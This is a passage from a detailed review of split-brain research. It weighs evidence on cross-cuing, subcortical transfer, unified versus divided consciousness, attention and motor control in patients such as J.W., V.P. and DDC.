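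The researchers then replaced the 2 with a 9, but only on the left. They did not tell J.W., and since no 9 ever appeared on the right, his left hemisphere had no reason to expect one. A 9 appeared in his left visual field 68 times, and he never said "nine", each time giving another digit from the current list. In a final run with only 8s and 9s on both sides, he got 85% right on the left, so he could recognize a 9 and say the word. Even in that run, he called the first two 9s "four". The left hemisphere seems to have been choosing from a list it had built from its own trials, helped by some signal about which item to pick.

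J.W. said several times that some of the left-field trials seemed different, and twice suggested that they contained two digits at once. Baynes and colleagues take this to mean that the right hemisphere could convey some discomfort at a wrong answer but not enough information to correct it. The frown in the red-or-green test worked because there was only one other colour to switch to. J.W.'s list had several digits and omitted the correct one, so discomfort at a wrong answer could not lead him to it.

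His mistakes are a clue to how the signal worked. He almost always got 1 right, however long the list was. He scored around chance or worse on 6, 7 and 8, often guessing 4 or 5 instead. Baynes and colleagues suggest that the right hemisphere made tiny movements of individual fingers on the right hand, which the left hemisphere could feel and translate into a number. One hand has five fingers, so this code would only work up to 5.

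J.W.'s scores are roughly compatible with this. Five signals, each read without error, could identify at most five of eight equally common digits, for a maximum score of 62.5%, and he scored 58%. But he scored only 60% with a list of five digits, for which five fingers would have been enough, so if he was using his fingers, the signals were noisy.

The experimenters had watched J.W.'s hands for cues, so the idea of finger signalling rests on his pattern of errors and not on any movement they saw. It also requires the right hemisphere to control individual fingers of the right hand, and in 1969 Gazzaniga had described a lasting inability to do this in human patients. Baynes and colleagues cite a later study in which two callosotomy patients did have some control of this kind, but they controlled the thumb, index and middle fingers of the right hand best. That would favour the digits 1, 2 and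 3, whereas J.W. was often better at 4 and 5 than at 2 and 3. Baynes and colleagues also do not rule out that a crude visual impression crossed inside the brain, since he called a 7 "one" more often than he called an 8 "one". The list dependence is much better established than the finger signalling.

Cuing explains J.W.'s picture naming less well. The line drawings came from a standard set of 260 that researchers had used with him for about ten years. Even if his left hemisphere had learned the whole set, it would need 8 bits to pick out one drawing, and five finger signals carry at most 2.3. The colour photographs were new to the experiments, so his left hemisphere had no set to learn. He still named about a quarter of these unpredictable pictures, so Baynes and colleagues concluded that cuing could not be the whole explanation and that his right hemisphere had gained some control of speech.

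J.W. could have used a partial cue to narrow the possibilities and then guessed. About a third of his errors with left-field pictures were correct but too general, such as "wild animal" for a deer. Baynes and colleagues reply that he made such errors at least as often with right-field pictures, where nothing had to cross between the hemispheres, but that comparison rests on only seven right-field errors. The cleanest evidence is about six correct names for the new photographs. Some of those photographs showed people J.W. knew, which would have made guessing easier.

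J.W.'s remarks about printed words weakly support the same conclusion as his picture naming. When the word "dog" appeared on the left, he named it correctly and then said it looked like a hound dog. He didn't seem to realize that he had been shown a word and not a picture. Baynes and colleagues suggest that his left hemisphere had heard him say the word and was explaining it. They concede that the same thing could have happened if the idea of a dog, but not its printed form, had crossed between the hemispheres.

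They designed another experiment in which the left hemisphere could not work out what the right hemisphere had to communicate. The experimenter told J.W. that whenever he saw the next word, he should say a different word, such as "book", instead of reading it. The next word, perhaps "dog", then appeared in only one visual field. A short series of words that included "dog" followed in both visual fields. If "dog" had first appeared on the left, only the right hemisphere had seen which word the rule applied to.

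In that condition, J.W. gave the substitute on 11 of 20 trials when the secret word appeared on the left, and on 4 of 20 when another word did. The difference was barely significant on a one-tailed test. He never gave the substitute when the secret word appeared on the right, although it appeared there only four times. So the right hemisphere was influencing what he said. Baynes and colleagues argue that a cue would have produced a score higher than 11 out of 20, since it had to mark only one word. But J.W. had been naming digits in experiments for years, whereas these runs were short and the rule changed each time, so the two hemispheres had little chance to settle on a new signal. An unpractised cue explains the score about as well as a right hemisphere that was only beginning to speak.

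The evidence that the right hemisphere can speak is stronger in V.P. About two and a half years after her surgery, she read aloud 38 of 40 nouns and verbs shown in her left visual field. That is far too accurate to be explained by cuing when the words are not limited to a known set. When a word straddled the midline, she read the halves as separate words, so that "father" became "fat" and "her", as expected if each hemisphere were reading its own half. However, her spared callosal fibres may have carried some of the words to the left hemisphere.

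## Tests that separate real transfer from its appearance

In the cuing experiments, one hemisphere gave the other at least some information about a stimulus. But two hemispheres can also produce a joint result without either informing the other. Michael Gazzaniga recalls in Scientific American that such a case nearly misled him and Alan Kingstone in the 1990s. They flashed the word "bow" to one hemisphere of a patient and "arrow" to the other, then asked him to draw what he had seen. He drew a bow and arrow, as if one hemisphere had received both words, combined them and guided the pen.

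A drawing of a bow and arrow can't show whether someone had both words in mind, because it looks the same if one hemisphere draws the bow and the other adds the arrow. Kingstone and Gazzaniga therefore turned to compound words whose parts look nothing like the whole. With "sky" on one side and "scraper" on the other, a person who had both words would probably draw a tall building. The patient drew a comb-like scraper with sky above it. *Unifying control over the body* (Volz, Hillyard and colleagues, 2018) reports that J.W. likewise never drew the food when he saw "hot" and "dog". His left hand first drew a fire, for the word his right hemisphere had received, and then a dog on top of it, for the word his left hemisphere had received.

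These literal drawings would show little if the patient drew every compound word literally, so the experimenters flashed "fire" and then "arm" to the right hemisphere alone. The left hand drew a rifle, not a burning arm. The right hemisphere could combine two words when it saw both, so the failure with "sky" and "scraper" came from splitting the pair between hemispheres. Gazzaniga concluded that the patient had combined the bow and the arrow on the paper, not in the brain.

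His explanation requires both hemispheres to use the same hand, although researchers had thought that each could direct only the fingers of the opposite hand. Miller and Kingstone (2005), in *Taking the high road on subcortical transfer*, tested this and found that each hemisphere could draw words with either hand. By itself, their result could also mean that the word had crossed to the hemisphere that normally controls the hand. But then that hemisphere would have had both "hot" and "dog", and it should sometimes have drawn the food, just as the right hemisphere drew a rifle. J.W. never did, so the hemispheres more likely took turns using the hand. Drawing may also need less finger control than it seems, because a person can move a pen from the shoulder and elbow, and both hemispheres help control the upper arm.

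The paper works somewhat like the shared medium in stigmergy, since it holds a joint product that neither hemisphere planned. It is less clear whether the second hemisphere responded to what the first had drawn. It may have used the fire as a guide to where the dog should go, or it may have just drawn a dog in the middle of the page. An experimenter could find out by covering the first part of the drawing before the second hemisphere began. Once the patient looks at the finished drawing, both hemispheres receive both halves. If he then calls it a bow and arrow, that is no evidence that information crossed between his hemispheres while he was drawing.

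### A right answer from one digit

A patient can also seem to combine two stimuli when one hemisphere guesses well from the one it received. This possibility became important in 1990, when the neuropsychologist Justine Sergent reported that L.B. and N.G. compared digits across the visual fields better when judging whether their values were equal than when judging whether the digits were the same. She proposed that abstract information could cross below the cortex even when a stimulus's appearance could not.

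Seymour and colleagues tried to repeat her results with J.W., V.P. and D.R. J.W. had performed at chance when judging whether digits in opposite visual fields were the same. When they asked him whether the digits were equal, he was still at chance, scoring 52.4% with the right hand and 44.8% with the left. He insisted that the two questions were the same, even after the experimenters had coached him to think about values.

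They then asked him to press the button on the side of the larger digit, a task Sergent's patients had done well. J.W. scored 72.7% with his right hand and 77.8% with his left. Guessing would give 50%, so these scores look like clear evidence that the hemispheres had compared their digits.

But a hemisphere can do this well without any information about the other digit. The digits ran from 1 to 9 and the two were always different on the trials that counted, so there were 9 × 8 = 72 ordered pairs. Suppose the left hemisphere receives a 7. Of the eight digits that could be on the other side, six are smaller, so it should choose its own side and will be right six times in eight. If it receives a 2, seven of the eight are larger, so it should choose the other side. With a 5 it can only guess, and will be right four times in eight. Adding up the correct answers for the digits 1 to 9 gives

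8 + 7 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 + 8 = 56,

and 56 out of 72 is 77.8%. J.W.'s left-hand score was exactly that, and his right-hand score was a little lower.

He also told the experimenters that he was using this strategy, and they had included a way to check. On half the trials, the same digit appeared on both sides, and they told him to guess. With his right hand, he chose the left side on 85% of these trials when the digit was between 1 and 4, but on only 13% when it was between 6 and 9. The left hemisphere should produce this pattern if it uses only the digit on the right. The left-hand answers had no such pattern, but Seymour and colleagues point out that control may have switched between the hemispheres during those trials. Faced with a pair of 2s, each hemisphere would choose the side it could not see, so switching between them would even out his choices. With different digits, the strategy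 would still be right 78% of the time, whichever hemisphere used it.

Even a cruder signal, such as one reliable bit indicating whether the other hemisphere's digit was below 5, would let a hemisphere that knew its own digit answer 66 of the 72 pairs correctly, or 92% instead of 78%. J.W. scored far below 92%, so his scores leave little room for even one useful bit.

To make the strategy useless, Seymour and colleagues used only pairs that were one apart, such as 3 and 4. A hemisphere that receives a 4 then has no basis for a guess, since the other digit is equally likely to be 3 or 5. They did not score trials containing a 1 or a 9, because either of those digits reveals the other. With one digit in each visual field, J.W.'s scores fell to 49.1% and 55.5%, neither reliably different from chance. When both digits were in one field and he answered with the hand opposite the hemisphere that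 received them, he scored at least 95.9%.

| J.W.'s task, one stimulus in each field | Right hand | Left hand | Best score from one side alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same or different | 47.6% | 53.6% | 50% |
| Equal or unequal | 52.4% | 44.8% | 50% |
| Which is larger, any two digits | 72.7% | 77.8% | 77.8% |
| Which is larger, digits one apart | 49.1% | 55.5% | 50% |
| Digit and group of dots, equal or unequal | 50.0% | 55.4% | 50% |

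The task in the last row tests Sergent's proposal most directly. A "4" and four dots look nothing alike, so matching them requires an abstract idea of quantity. If abstract information crossed more easily than visual detail, this task should have been easier than comparing two digits, but J.W., V.P. and D.R. all performed at chance.

Sergent had also suggested that a brief flash might not leave enough time for information to cross. Seymour and colleagues used mirrors linked to an eye-tracker to keep the digits in their separate fields until J.W. answered. He looked for about three times as long and scored 54.6%. With only 108 trials, that rules out good performance but not a small improvement. In a separate experiment that required no comparison, J.W. had to decide quickly whether a capital letter was H or T, just after a lower-case h or t had appeared in the other field. If the lower-case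 letter's identity had crossed, a match should have made him faster, but it made no measurable difference.

D.R.'s results show how easily chance can look like transfer. She averaged about 58% over her first three blocks of the larger-digit task. The experimenters ran three more because her scores varied so much, and her overall average dropped to 51.2%. V.P. scored 59.9% with the right hand and 57.0% with the left, over enough trials to make luck an unlikely explanation. But she has spared callosal fibres, so her small success can't be attributed to a route below the cortex.

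### What Sergent's patients could do

The one-digit strategy does not fully explain Sergent's findings. Seymour and colleagues acknowledge that her patients sometimes scored above 78%, which is higher than a hemisphere can consistently score using only its own digit.

They offer another explanation, which they call response readiness. Suppose a larger digit makes a hemisphere readier to respond. If an 8 appears on the left and a 3 on the right, the right hemisphere prepares a stronger command to press the left button, which overrides the left hemisphere's command. The answer is correct, although neither hemisphere has any information about the other's digit. J.W.'s results provide some support for this. He could name a digit shown to his right hemisphere when there were only two possibilities, yet could not compare the same two digits across the visual fields. His right hemisphere could apparently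 help prepare one of two answers without telling the left hemisphere what it had seen.

In this account the hemispheres do not exchange digits, but their commands still have to compete somewhere. Seymour and colleagues suggest that structures outside the cortex coordinate them. The two commands would then interact inside the body, and probably inside the brain, whereas the bow and arrow were combined on paper. "No transfer" here means that neither hemisphere learns what the other has seen, not that the two are completely separate.

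Response readiness readily explains correct answers to "which is larger?" but less easily explains correct answers to "same or different?". Two 3s and two 8s both call for "same", while a 3 and an 8 call for "different", so no fixed strength of response to a single digit can give the right answer. L.B. made same-or-different judgements consistently in Sergent's work, though not in Johnson's earlier tests. He could also name most digits in his left field after a delay, which would have given his left hemisphere both digits to compare. Information about the stimulus therefore seems to have reached the other hemisphere in L.B., through either a cue or a nerve pathway. Sergent was right that the textbook account of complete isolation does not fit him.

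Seymour and colleagues could not explain why her patients differed from theirs. The surgeries make the difference more puzzling, because J.W., V.P. and D.R. kept the anterior commissure, yet did worse than L.B. and N.G., who lost it. Early scans left doubt about whether L.B.'s corpus callosum was fully cut, but that would not explain N.G.'s results.

Even J.W. could combine some information across the midline. In a 1984 experiment by Jeffrey Holtzman, J.W. judged whether a cluster of Xs on the left was higher than, lower than or level with one on the right. He did best when the difference was large, and complained that the cluster on the left looked like a "shadowy blob". According to de Haan and colleagues, split-brain patients are also highly accurate at judging whether two tilted line segments, one in each field, would join up or run parallel if extended. They can also tell whether two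 dots, flashed one after the other on opposite sides, appear as a single moving dot. Position and motion seem to cross much more easily than shape or meaning, which is the reverse of what Sergent proposed.

### Either hand, or speech

Everyone in the recent dispute accepts that most patients fail to compare shapes across the midline. They disagree about how patients report one stimulus at a time. On the textbook account, the left hand should do well with stimuli in the left visual field and badly with those in the right, while speech and the right hand should do the reverse. Success should therefore depend on the combination of visual field and response, which statisticians call an interaction.

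Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017), in *Split brain: divided perception but undivided consciousness*, looked for this interaction in two patients and did not find it. They tracked the patients' eyes during the flashes, and each patient answered with the left hand, the right hand or in words. Rosen (2018), in *One Brain. Two Minds?*, reports that the patients detected stimuli almost perfectly and located them well above chance, regardless of how they answered. In further tests, one of the patients could compare stimuli within a visual field but not between fields. He was better at naming pictures on the right and at matching pictures on the left. How he answered again made no difference, even when he was confident.

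Pinto, Neville and colleagues concluded that the operation divides visual perception but leaves a single conscious perceiver. Earlier experiments had produced parts of the same pattern. De Haan and colleagues describe a 1994 study in which patients could identify letters in either visual field with either hand, but mostly could not compare the same letters across fields. In a 1972 study, patients saw a face made of two different halves, one in each field. They usually chose a picture that matched the left half, whichever hand they used, but when they named the face, they usually named the one on the right.

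The face experiment suggests how this pattern could arise without transfer. Perhaps the task determines which hemisphere takes over, and that hemisphere then points with either hand. Matching would favour the right hemisphere and naming would favour the left, as with the faces. This would explain the results for the two hands, but not correct spoken answers about things on the left, unless the right hemisphere could speak or cue the left.

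A missing interaction is also weaker evidence than a large difference. Where the patients were almost perfect, there was little room for one hand to do better than the other. The tests of naming and picture matching avoid that problem, but their results come from one person. The University of Amsterdam's *Split brain does not lead to split consciousness* (2017) said that Yair Pinto planned to test more patients to see whether the results held up. Jarrett (2017), in *Looks like we're going to have to re-write the textbooks*, raises the possibility that the original split may be real but temporary, since the tests took place many years after surgery. In that case, the older studies and the new one could both be right about their own patients.

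### Was it cuing?

Rosen sets out the 2017 study's four reasons for rejecting cross-cuing. Cues could not carry enough information, performance still differed between the visual fields, and the patient's hands could not touch. He also responded to the colour of a circle about as fast when the circle and his hand were on opposite sides as when they were on the same side, although sending a cue should have taken extra time.

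Lukas Volz and Gazzaniga replied in a review that the eye-tracker had monitored the patient's gaze while the stimulus was on the screen but not while he answered. If the right hemisphere turned the eyes towards where a dot had been, the left hemisphere could use the new eye position to report the dot's location. Pinto, Lamme and de Haan (2017) argued in a letter, *Cross-cueing cannot explain unified control in split-brain patients*, that cross-cuing could not explain why the type of response made no difference. Rosen notes that Pinto and his colleagues found Volz and Gazzaniga's other suggestion, transfer through pathways below the cortex, more plausible. They also complained that nobody had defined cross-cuing clearly.

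Volz and colleagues accepted the complaint about the definition but kept their explanation. They argued that a tiny movement of the eyes or face could reveal an object's location, but that its identity would be much harder to convey. Cuing therefore predicts that a patient can report where something was in the "wrong" field but not what it was. They wrote that the 2017 study had found this pattern. But Pinto, Neville and colleagues had reported performance well above chance for identity and orientation too, with every type of response. If that report is right, the results don't fit the prediction as well as Volz and colleagues suggest. Cuing could still explain some of the identity results if the patient was choosing from a short list.

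The argument about speed is also inconclusive. Volz and colleagues suggest that after many years of practice a cue might be nearly as fast as direct processing inside one hemisphere. Patients would have a strong reason to develop such cues, because a driver, for example, has to react quickly to an obstacle on either side. Volz and colleagues also fault the study for not reporting how long the spoken answers took, because a delay for things on the left would point to cuing or another kind of transfer. In Gazzaniga and Hillyard's 1971 experiment, L.B. and another patient, C.C., took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds longer to name one of two numbers when it appeared on the left. But if a practised cue can be too fast to notice, equal times would not count against cuing.

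Volz and colleagues suggest ways round this. Experimenters could record eye movements and muscle activity throughout each trial, and use brain recordings to find which hemisphere was contributing. If the patient still reported identities correctly when no recorded movement carried the information, cuing would be a much less likely explanation. They also raise ipsilateral control, which could account for pointing and perhaps for the speed of the colour responses, but they accept that it cannot explain the spoken answers.

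Pinto and colleagues later rejected both alternatives. They saw little evidence that a hemisphere could direct fine movements of the hand on its own side. They also argued that patients have no reason to develop elaborate cues, because eye and head movements already inform both hemispheres in daily life. Miller and Kingstone's drawings are evidence against the first claim. The second is reasonable for life at home, but some patients spent years in laboratories where they were not allowed to look around. J.W.'s improvement at naming digits suggests that patients could learn new strategies there.

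Michael Corballis and three colleagues argued in the same journal in 2018 that both sides were paying too much attention to cuing. They favoured a route through the midbrain, which the operation leaves intact, and cited earlier experiments as support. Rosen thinks they make a strong case. This route would explain the reports of location especially well, since even J.W. could compare positions across the midline. It explains the naming of pictures less well, because the same patients cannot match two simple shapes across fields. If enough information crosses to name a square on the left, it is odd that the patient can't tell whether the shape on the right is also a square.

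### DDC, one shape at a time

Pinto and colleagues studied this puzzle in 2023 with DDC. When he compared two shapes in opposite visual fields, he performed at chance but was often highly confident. His more confident answers were more accurate when both shapes were in the same field, but his confidence didn't predict his accuracy when they were in opposite fields. Pinto and colleagues suggested that he was relying on a fast, automatic process without realizing that the surgery had broken it. They proposed that he might still be able to use a slower, more deliberate process if the task forced him to.

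So they designed a task that he could not do at a glance. A square or a circle appeared on one side for 0.12 seconds. The experimenter waited until DDC was looking at the centre again, then showed an X or a question mark for 0.12 seconds on either the same side or the opposite one. He had to say "X" if it was an X, or name the shape he had seen earlier if it was a question mark. He answered aloud in all 192 trials.

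He was right on 80.8% of trials when the two stimuli appeared on opposite sides and 74.2% when they appeared on the same side. He could report an X without remembering the shape, so the trials with a question mark are the better test. On those he scored 68.7% across sides and 58.7% within a side. In a control test with the same stimuli, he was still at chance when comparing two of them directly across the midline. Pinto and colleagues conclude that conscious, deliberate processing remains unified in DDC while automatic processing is split.

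The question-mark scores are less impressive than they first appear. Pinto and colleagues report that both were far above chance, but with three possible answers, chance could mean one in three. If DDC recognized the question mark and then guessed between square and circle, he would be right half the time. With at most 48 question-mark trials of each kind, the standard error around 50% is about 7 points, so the same-side score of 58.7% is within the range of luck. The opposite-side score of 68.7% is about two and a half standard errors above 50%. That is decent evidence, but the score is far from the "almost perfect recollection" they describe.

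It also matters which side the shape was on. If DDC's left hemisphere does the talking, as is usual, it has to find out which shape was shown when the shape appears on the left and the question mark on the right. When the sides are swapped, it already has the shape and only needs to find out that the second stimulus was not an X. That should be much easier, because the question mark was a different colour from the X and nearly five times as bright, so a crude impression would be enough. The 68.7% combines the two arrangements. If DDC got about 87% in the easy one and 50% in the hard one, the average would be almost the same, even though no information about the shape had crossed. Reporting the two scores separately would show whether this happened.

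The same-side trials are a poor comparison for a similar reason. When both stimuli appeared on the left, a spoken answer needed information from the right hemisphere about the symbol and, on question-mark trials, about the shape too. Only trials with both stimuli on the right needed no transfer between hemispheres. That might be part of why DDC did no better when the stimuli were on the same side than when they were on opposite sides.

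Pinto and colleagues consider whether the pause between stimuli gave DDC time for cuing. They reply that a partially split patient in an earlier study failed a matching task with a delay, and that cuing here would need a deliberate strategy, which DDC should have noticed. None of their patients had mentioned such a strategy. Their silence is reasonable evidence against an elaborate strategy, since L.B. had admitted to silent counting and J.W. had described how he guessed from one digit. It is weaker evidence against a small habitual movement, which a patient might make without noticing. Cuing would also be easiest in a task like this one, where the only options are a square and a circle.

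Unlike the old task, the new one had one shape instead of two, fewer possible shapes, a pause, and a memory question instead of a comparison. A simple way to test the deliberate approach separately from these changes would be to keep the original same-or-different task but have DDC name each shape before comparing them. If he could reliably name the shape on the left, he should then be able to compare the two, and if he still failed, the problem would be in the comparison.

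### What the joint review concluded

De Haan and colleagues include people from both sides of the 2017 dispute, among them Pinto, Volz, Hillyard and Michael Corballis. They agreed that the evidence was not enough to decide whether a split-brain patient has one conscious perspective or two. They wrote that perception is largely divided, while control of responses seems largely unified under certain conditions. This might be because two agents coordinate what they do, or because one agent experiences two streams of information that don't fit together, as when a film's sound and picture are out of sync. They also allowed for intermediate answers, such as two perspectives that share some experiences but not others.

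The answer would matter for theories of consciousness. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. Each hemisphere has its own frontal hub for broadcasting. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to how strongly the parts of a system are integrated, and after the surgery integration is much stronger within each hemisphere than between the two. Both theories appear to predict two conscious agents. Recurrent processing theory separates consciousness from the ability to report it, so one mind could have experiences that it cannot combine in a single answer.

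Volz and colleagues had argued for two streams partly because split-brain patients can sometimes do more than other people. In one experiment, patients remembered two sequences of visual patterns at once, one in each visual field, while people with intact brains could not. In another, patients found a target about twice as fast when the display was spread over both fields, but the controls did not. These are good signs that the hemispheres worked independently. But according to the joint review, many unconscious processes run in parallel in a healthy brain too, so independent processing does not establish independent consciousness.

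The reviewers propose a test of whether the hemispheres make independent decisions. A patient would choose freely among four options and indicate the choice by imagining something specific, such as an activity, instead of speaking or pointing. Researchers would then use brain scans to read the choice from each hemisphere separately. This avoids the problem that both hemispheres can use the same hand. The reviewers say that if the two choices were unrelated, that would seriously challenge the idea of a single mind.

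Two independent choosers with no preferences among the four options would agree on 25% of trials. A single chooser would produce complete agreement if the scans were perfect, but they would not be. Suppose the scans identified the choice correctly 70% of the time in each hemisphere, with errors spread evenly over the other three options. The two readings would then agree on 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 52% of trials, which is easy to distinguish from 25%.

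However, shared preferences would make this comparison unreliable. If each hemisphere independently chose the same favourite 70% of the time and each of the other three options 10%, perfect scans would also show 52% agreement. Two hemispheres with a shared history may well have the same favourites, as L.B.'s gestures about public figures suggest. The experimenters would therefore have to compare the agreement with the level expected from each hemisphere's own preferences. Even agreement above that level could come from a cue or a surviving nerve pathway.

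Disagreement would be stronger evidence, but only if both hemispheres had understood the instructions. If the right hemisphere had not, the scanner would pick up noise there, and the noise would look like an independent choice. So the researchers would first have to ask each hemisphere to imagine a specified option and confirm that they could identify that option from the scan.

The reviewers also suggest measuring the P300, a change in the brain's electrical activity that may accompany conscious recognition of a target. In an earlier study, split-brain patients had a smaller P300 when targets appeared on both sides at once than when a target appeared on only one side. The reviewers take this as a sign of some integration, but two separate perceivers competing for a shared supply of attention might produce the same reduction.

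Another test could help establish whether the right hemisphere is conscious. In people with normal or reduced consciousness, a low tone after three high ones produces a related brain response. If that pattern repeats many times and the fourth tone is then high, only people with normal consciousness respond to the change. The reviewers suggest using such methods with split-brain patients, and also studying people whose surgeons have disconnected an entire hemisphere but left it in the skull with its blood supply. That hemisphere could not move a muscle to give a cue. It would presumably receive no sounds either, so researchers would need a measure that does not depend on the senses.

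## Nerve pathways that survive the surgery

After split-brain surgery, the two sides of the brain still connect through the brainstem, including the midbrain, and through the cerebellum. Many patients also keep the anterior commissure. Researchers test what these routes can carry by varying the information that has to cross between the hemispheres and seeing where patients succeed and fail.

### Where, but not what

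*Perceptual and Attentional Processes Following Callosal Section in Humans* (Gazzaniga, 1987) describes one of the clearest experiments of this kind, run by Jeffrey Holtzman, who tested J.W. with the clusters of Xs. Each visual field contained four Xs arranged in a square, and a circle flashed around one of them. On some trials, patients had to look at the circled X. On others, they had to look at the X in the same position in the other field. For example, if the circle flashed around the top left X in one field, they had to look at the top left X in the other. Patients did this easily.

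Holtzman then replaced the Xs with four different shapes and shuffled their positions on every trial. Patients now had to look at the shape that matched the circled one, which they could do within a field but not between fields. Both tasks required 2 bits of information to cross, enough to pick out one of four positions or shapes, but only position got across.

The most likely route for information about position is through the superior colliculi, a pair of small bumps on the back of the midbrain that help turn the eyes towards things. The surgery spares fibres that connect the two. But a tiny shift of gaze could have acted as a cue, as with other reports of location.

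The colliculi receive some signals directly from the eyes, so they might be able to locate things without the cortex. Holtzman and Gazzaniga tested this with B.H., a 34-year-old woman who had lost her left visual field after surgery on the visual cortex of her right hemisphere. She located a circle accurately when it appeared on her right, but on her left she did no better than the 25% expected from guessing. Gazzaniga concluded that the midbrain can pass on an object's position only if the visual cortex is working too. This conclusion rests on one patient, and other researchers have reported people with similar damage who can locate things they say they cannot see.

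It is also unclear how far from the centre of the visual field this sharing extends. Reuter-Lorenz and Miller, in *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Human Laterality*, say that it may work only in the central part. That is hard to reconcile with the finding that patients can locate a flash anywhere in the visual field. De Haan and colleagues support this finding with work going back to Trevarthen and Sperry in 1973. Holtzman's displays cannot settle the question because the Xs lay within about 4 degrees of the midline.

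Some information about size may also cross. In *Cortical and Subcortical Interhemispheric Interactions Following Partial and Complete Callosotomy*, Funnell, Corballis and Gazzaniga accept that patients can transfer coarse distinctions such as large versus small. They point out that this could raise guesses above chance, making it look as if an object's identity had crossed.

The evidence on motion is mixed. In the best-known experiment, a light flashed on one side and then on the other. Patients pointed to an arrow to show which way the light had moved, or to a card with two dots to show that both lights had come on together. Two of the three patients chose the correct arrow. Gazzaniga objected that the cards had led them to expect movement, so they could have noticed one light on each side and assumed that the light had moved.

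To avoid this, the experimenters showed J.W. a mixture of single lights, pairs within one field and pairs split between the fields, and asked only whether he saw movement. In a typical block of 60 trials, he made no errors when both lights were in one field and answered "no" every time they were in different fields. He also could not say which of two lights had come first. Gazzaniga left the question open because J.W. may just have wanted more evidence before saying yes.

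### One focus of attention, two searches

People respond faster to a target if a cue shows them where it will appear, even when they keep their eyes still. Holtzman used this effect to test whether each hemisphere directs attention separately. An X flashed in one cell of a grid, and 1.5 seconds later a digit appeared, either in that cell or in the matching cell on the other side. J.W. and another patient, P.S., benefited from the cue whichever hemisphere had received it.

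In the next experiment, J.W. looked at the centre of a screen with an empty box on each side and judged whether a digit that appeared in one of them was odd or even. Before each digit, he saw either a pair of arrows or a pair of uninformative Xs, with one symbol in each visual field. He answered faster when both arrows pointed to the box where the digit was about to appear. When the arrows pointed to different boxes, his times were closer to those after the Xs. If each hemisphere could attend to its own side, he should have been ready for both boxes and just as fast as when the arrows agreed. Like people with intact brains, he apparently could not prepare for two places at once.

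The hemispheres also seem to share a limit on how much they can do. In one test, each hemisphere received a series of three shapes and then had to recognize one of them. Each did better when the other's series was one shape repeated three times. In a later study, one hemisphere of J.W. or V.P. learned a list of 10 words while the other learned 2, 10 or 20. Recognition of the 10-word list was better when the other list was shorter. This second result is weak because the effect was statistically significant for J.W. and for the two patients combined, but not for V.P. alone.

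Two systems can share a limit without exchanging any content. For example, if the brainstem supplies both hemispheres with alertness, a demanding task on one side could leave less alertness for the other, even though neither hemisphere learned what the other was doing.

Visual search gives a different result. In the experiment by Steven Luck and colleagues mentioned earlier, patients found a target about twice as fast when the display was spread over both visual fields. If one searcher checks items one at a time, each extra item adds a fixed amount of time. If two searchers split the items equally, each extra item should add half as much time, because each searcher checks only half the display. The patients' times fit two searchers, while those of people with intact brains fit one.

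So J.W. could not prepare for two places, yet patients could search two places at once. Timing may explain the difference. Preparing for a digit means choosing a location before anything appears, and the midbrain may allow only one choice at a time, since it also steers a single pair of eyes. Once the items are on the screen, each hemisphere can search its own half with its own visual cortex. This explanation fits both results, but neither experiment tested it directly.

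### Arms, fingers and competing commands

Ipsilateral control relies on the minority of movement fibres that do not cross to the other side of the body, and these mainly serve the trunk and upper arm. Franz (2012), in *The Allocation of Attention to Learning of Goal-Directed Actions*, cites early evidence that patients could obey spoken commands with the left shoulder, elbow and wrist, but not with the left fingers. Their left hemispheres could apparently direct the left arm as far as the wrist.

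Bekir and colleagues asked their patients to close their eyes and make gestures such as a thumbs-up or a fist. TJ made only 4 of 12 correctly with her left hand. She got all 9 right with the same hand when she could watch the experimenter and copy the gestures, so the hand worked normally. LJ, another patient with a full callosotomy, got none of 3 right with his left hand.

These failures are more informative than a success would have been, because a left hand can obey a spoken command if either the left hemisphere controls its fingers or the right hemisphere understands the words. TJ's failures suggest that she could not rely on either ability. The third patient with a full callosotomy, NR, had little trouble with the task, and Bekir and colleagues suspect that both of his hemispheres understand speech.

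Separate control of the two hands can be an advantage. Reuter-Lorenz and Miller describe an experiment by Elizabeth Franz and colleagues (1996) in which split-brain patients copied two different shapes at once, one with each hand. The patients were faster and more accurate than people with intact brains, whose plans for the two hands interfere with each other. Cutting the corpus callosum seems to remove both this interference and the means of adjusting one plan to the other, which fits with the patients' trouble learning to use an Etch A Sketch.

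Many tasks allow only one response, however, so something has to prevent the hemispheres from giving two. According to Reuter-Lorenz and Miller, each hemisphere can block the other's response, which lets the more capable hemisphere take over. They think this may be why open conflicts between the hands become rarer after the first months.

A test with letters suggests how the hemispheres can reach a joint answer with very little exchange. J.W. and V.P. saw two letters and had to say whether at least one was a vowel. With one vowel in each field, they took about 0.8 seconds. With one consonant in each field, they took about 1.5 seconds with the right hand and 1.7 with the left, and their accuracy fell to about 75%. Gazzaniga proposes that either hemisphere answers "yes" as soon as it receives a vowel, and that one of them eventually answers "no" if no "yes" comes. On this account, each hemisphere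 needs to detect only that the other has not responded, not which letter it received.

The basal ganglia, clusters of cells deep in the brain, help select actions, and Franz proposes that they play a large part in this. They exchange signals with the cortex through the thalamus, a relay station near the centre of the brain. Franz's proposal would explain how two cortices can produce one stream of behaviour, but the split-brain results do not show where the selection takes place.

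### Two lights are faster than one

The simplest test of how signals cross between the hemispheres is to flash a light on the left or right and have the person press a button as soon as it appears. When the light and the responding hand are on the same side, one hemisphere can both detect the light and move the hand. When they are on opposite sides, people with intact brains take a few thousandths of a second longer. Researchers usually treat this delay as the time a signal needs to cross the corpus callosum.

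In another version, lights sometimes appear on both sides at once, and people respond faster to two lights than to one. This is called the redundant-target effect. Cutting the corpus callosum increases the effect, although one might expect the surgery to reduce it by preventing the hemispheres from combining the two lights.

*Interhemispheric Integration after Callosotomy* (Westerhausen, 2022) pooled individual patients' published results. The crossing-delay analysis covered 38 patients in 22 studies, and the analysis of the redundant-target effect covered 22 patients in 10 studies. The table gives the averages in milliseconds (ms), with the gain measured against the faster of the two single-light conditions.

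| Group | Extra time when light and hand are on opposite sides | Time gained when a second light appears |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intact brains | 2.9 ms | 13.9 ms |
| Partial callosotomy, rear part spared | 8.8 ms | 30.3 ms |
| Full callosotomy | 43.5 ms | 36.6 ms |
| Commissurotomy | 60.6 ms | 51.9 ms |

The last two figures in the right-hand column come from few patients, and the commissurotomy figure comes from only three. Across all patients with a fully cut corpus callosum, the average gain was 42.8 ms, about three times that of people with intact brains.

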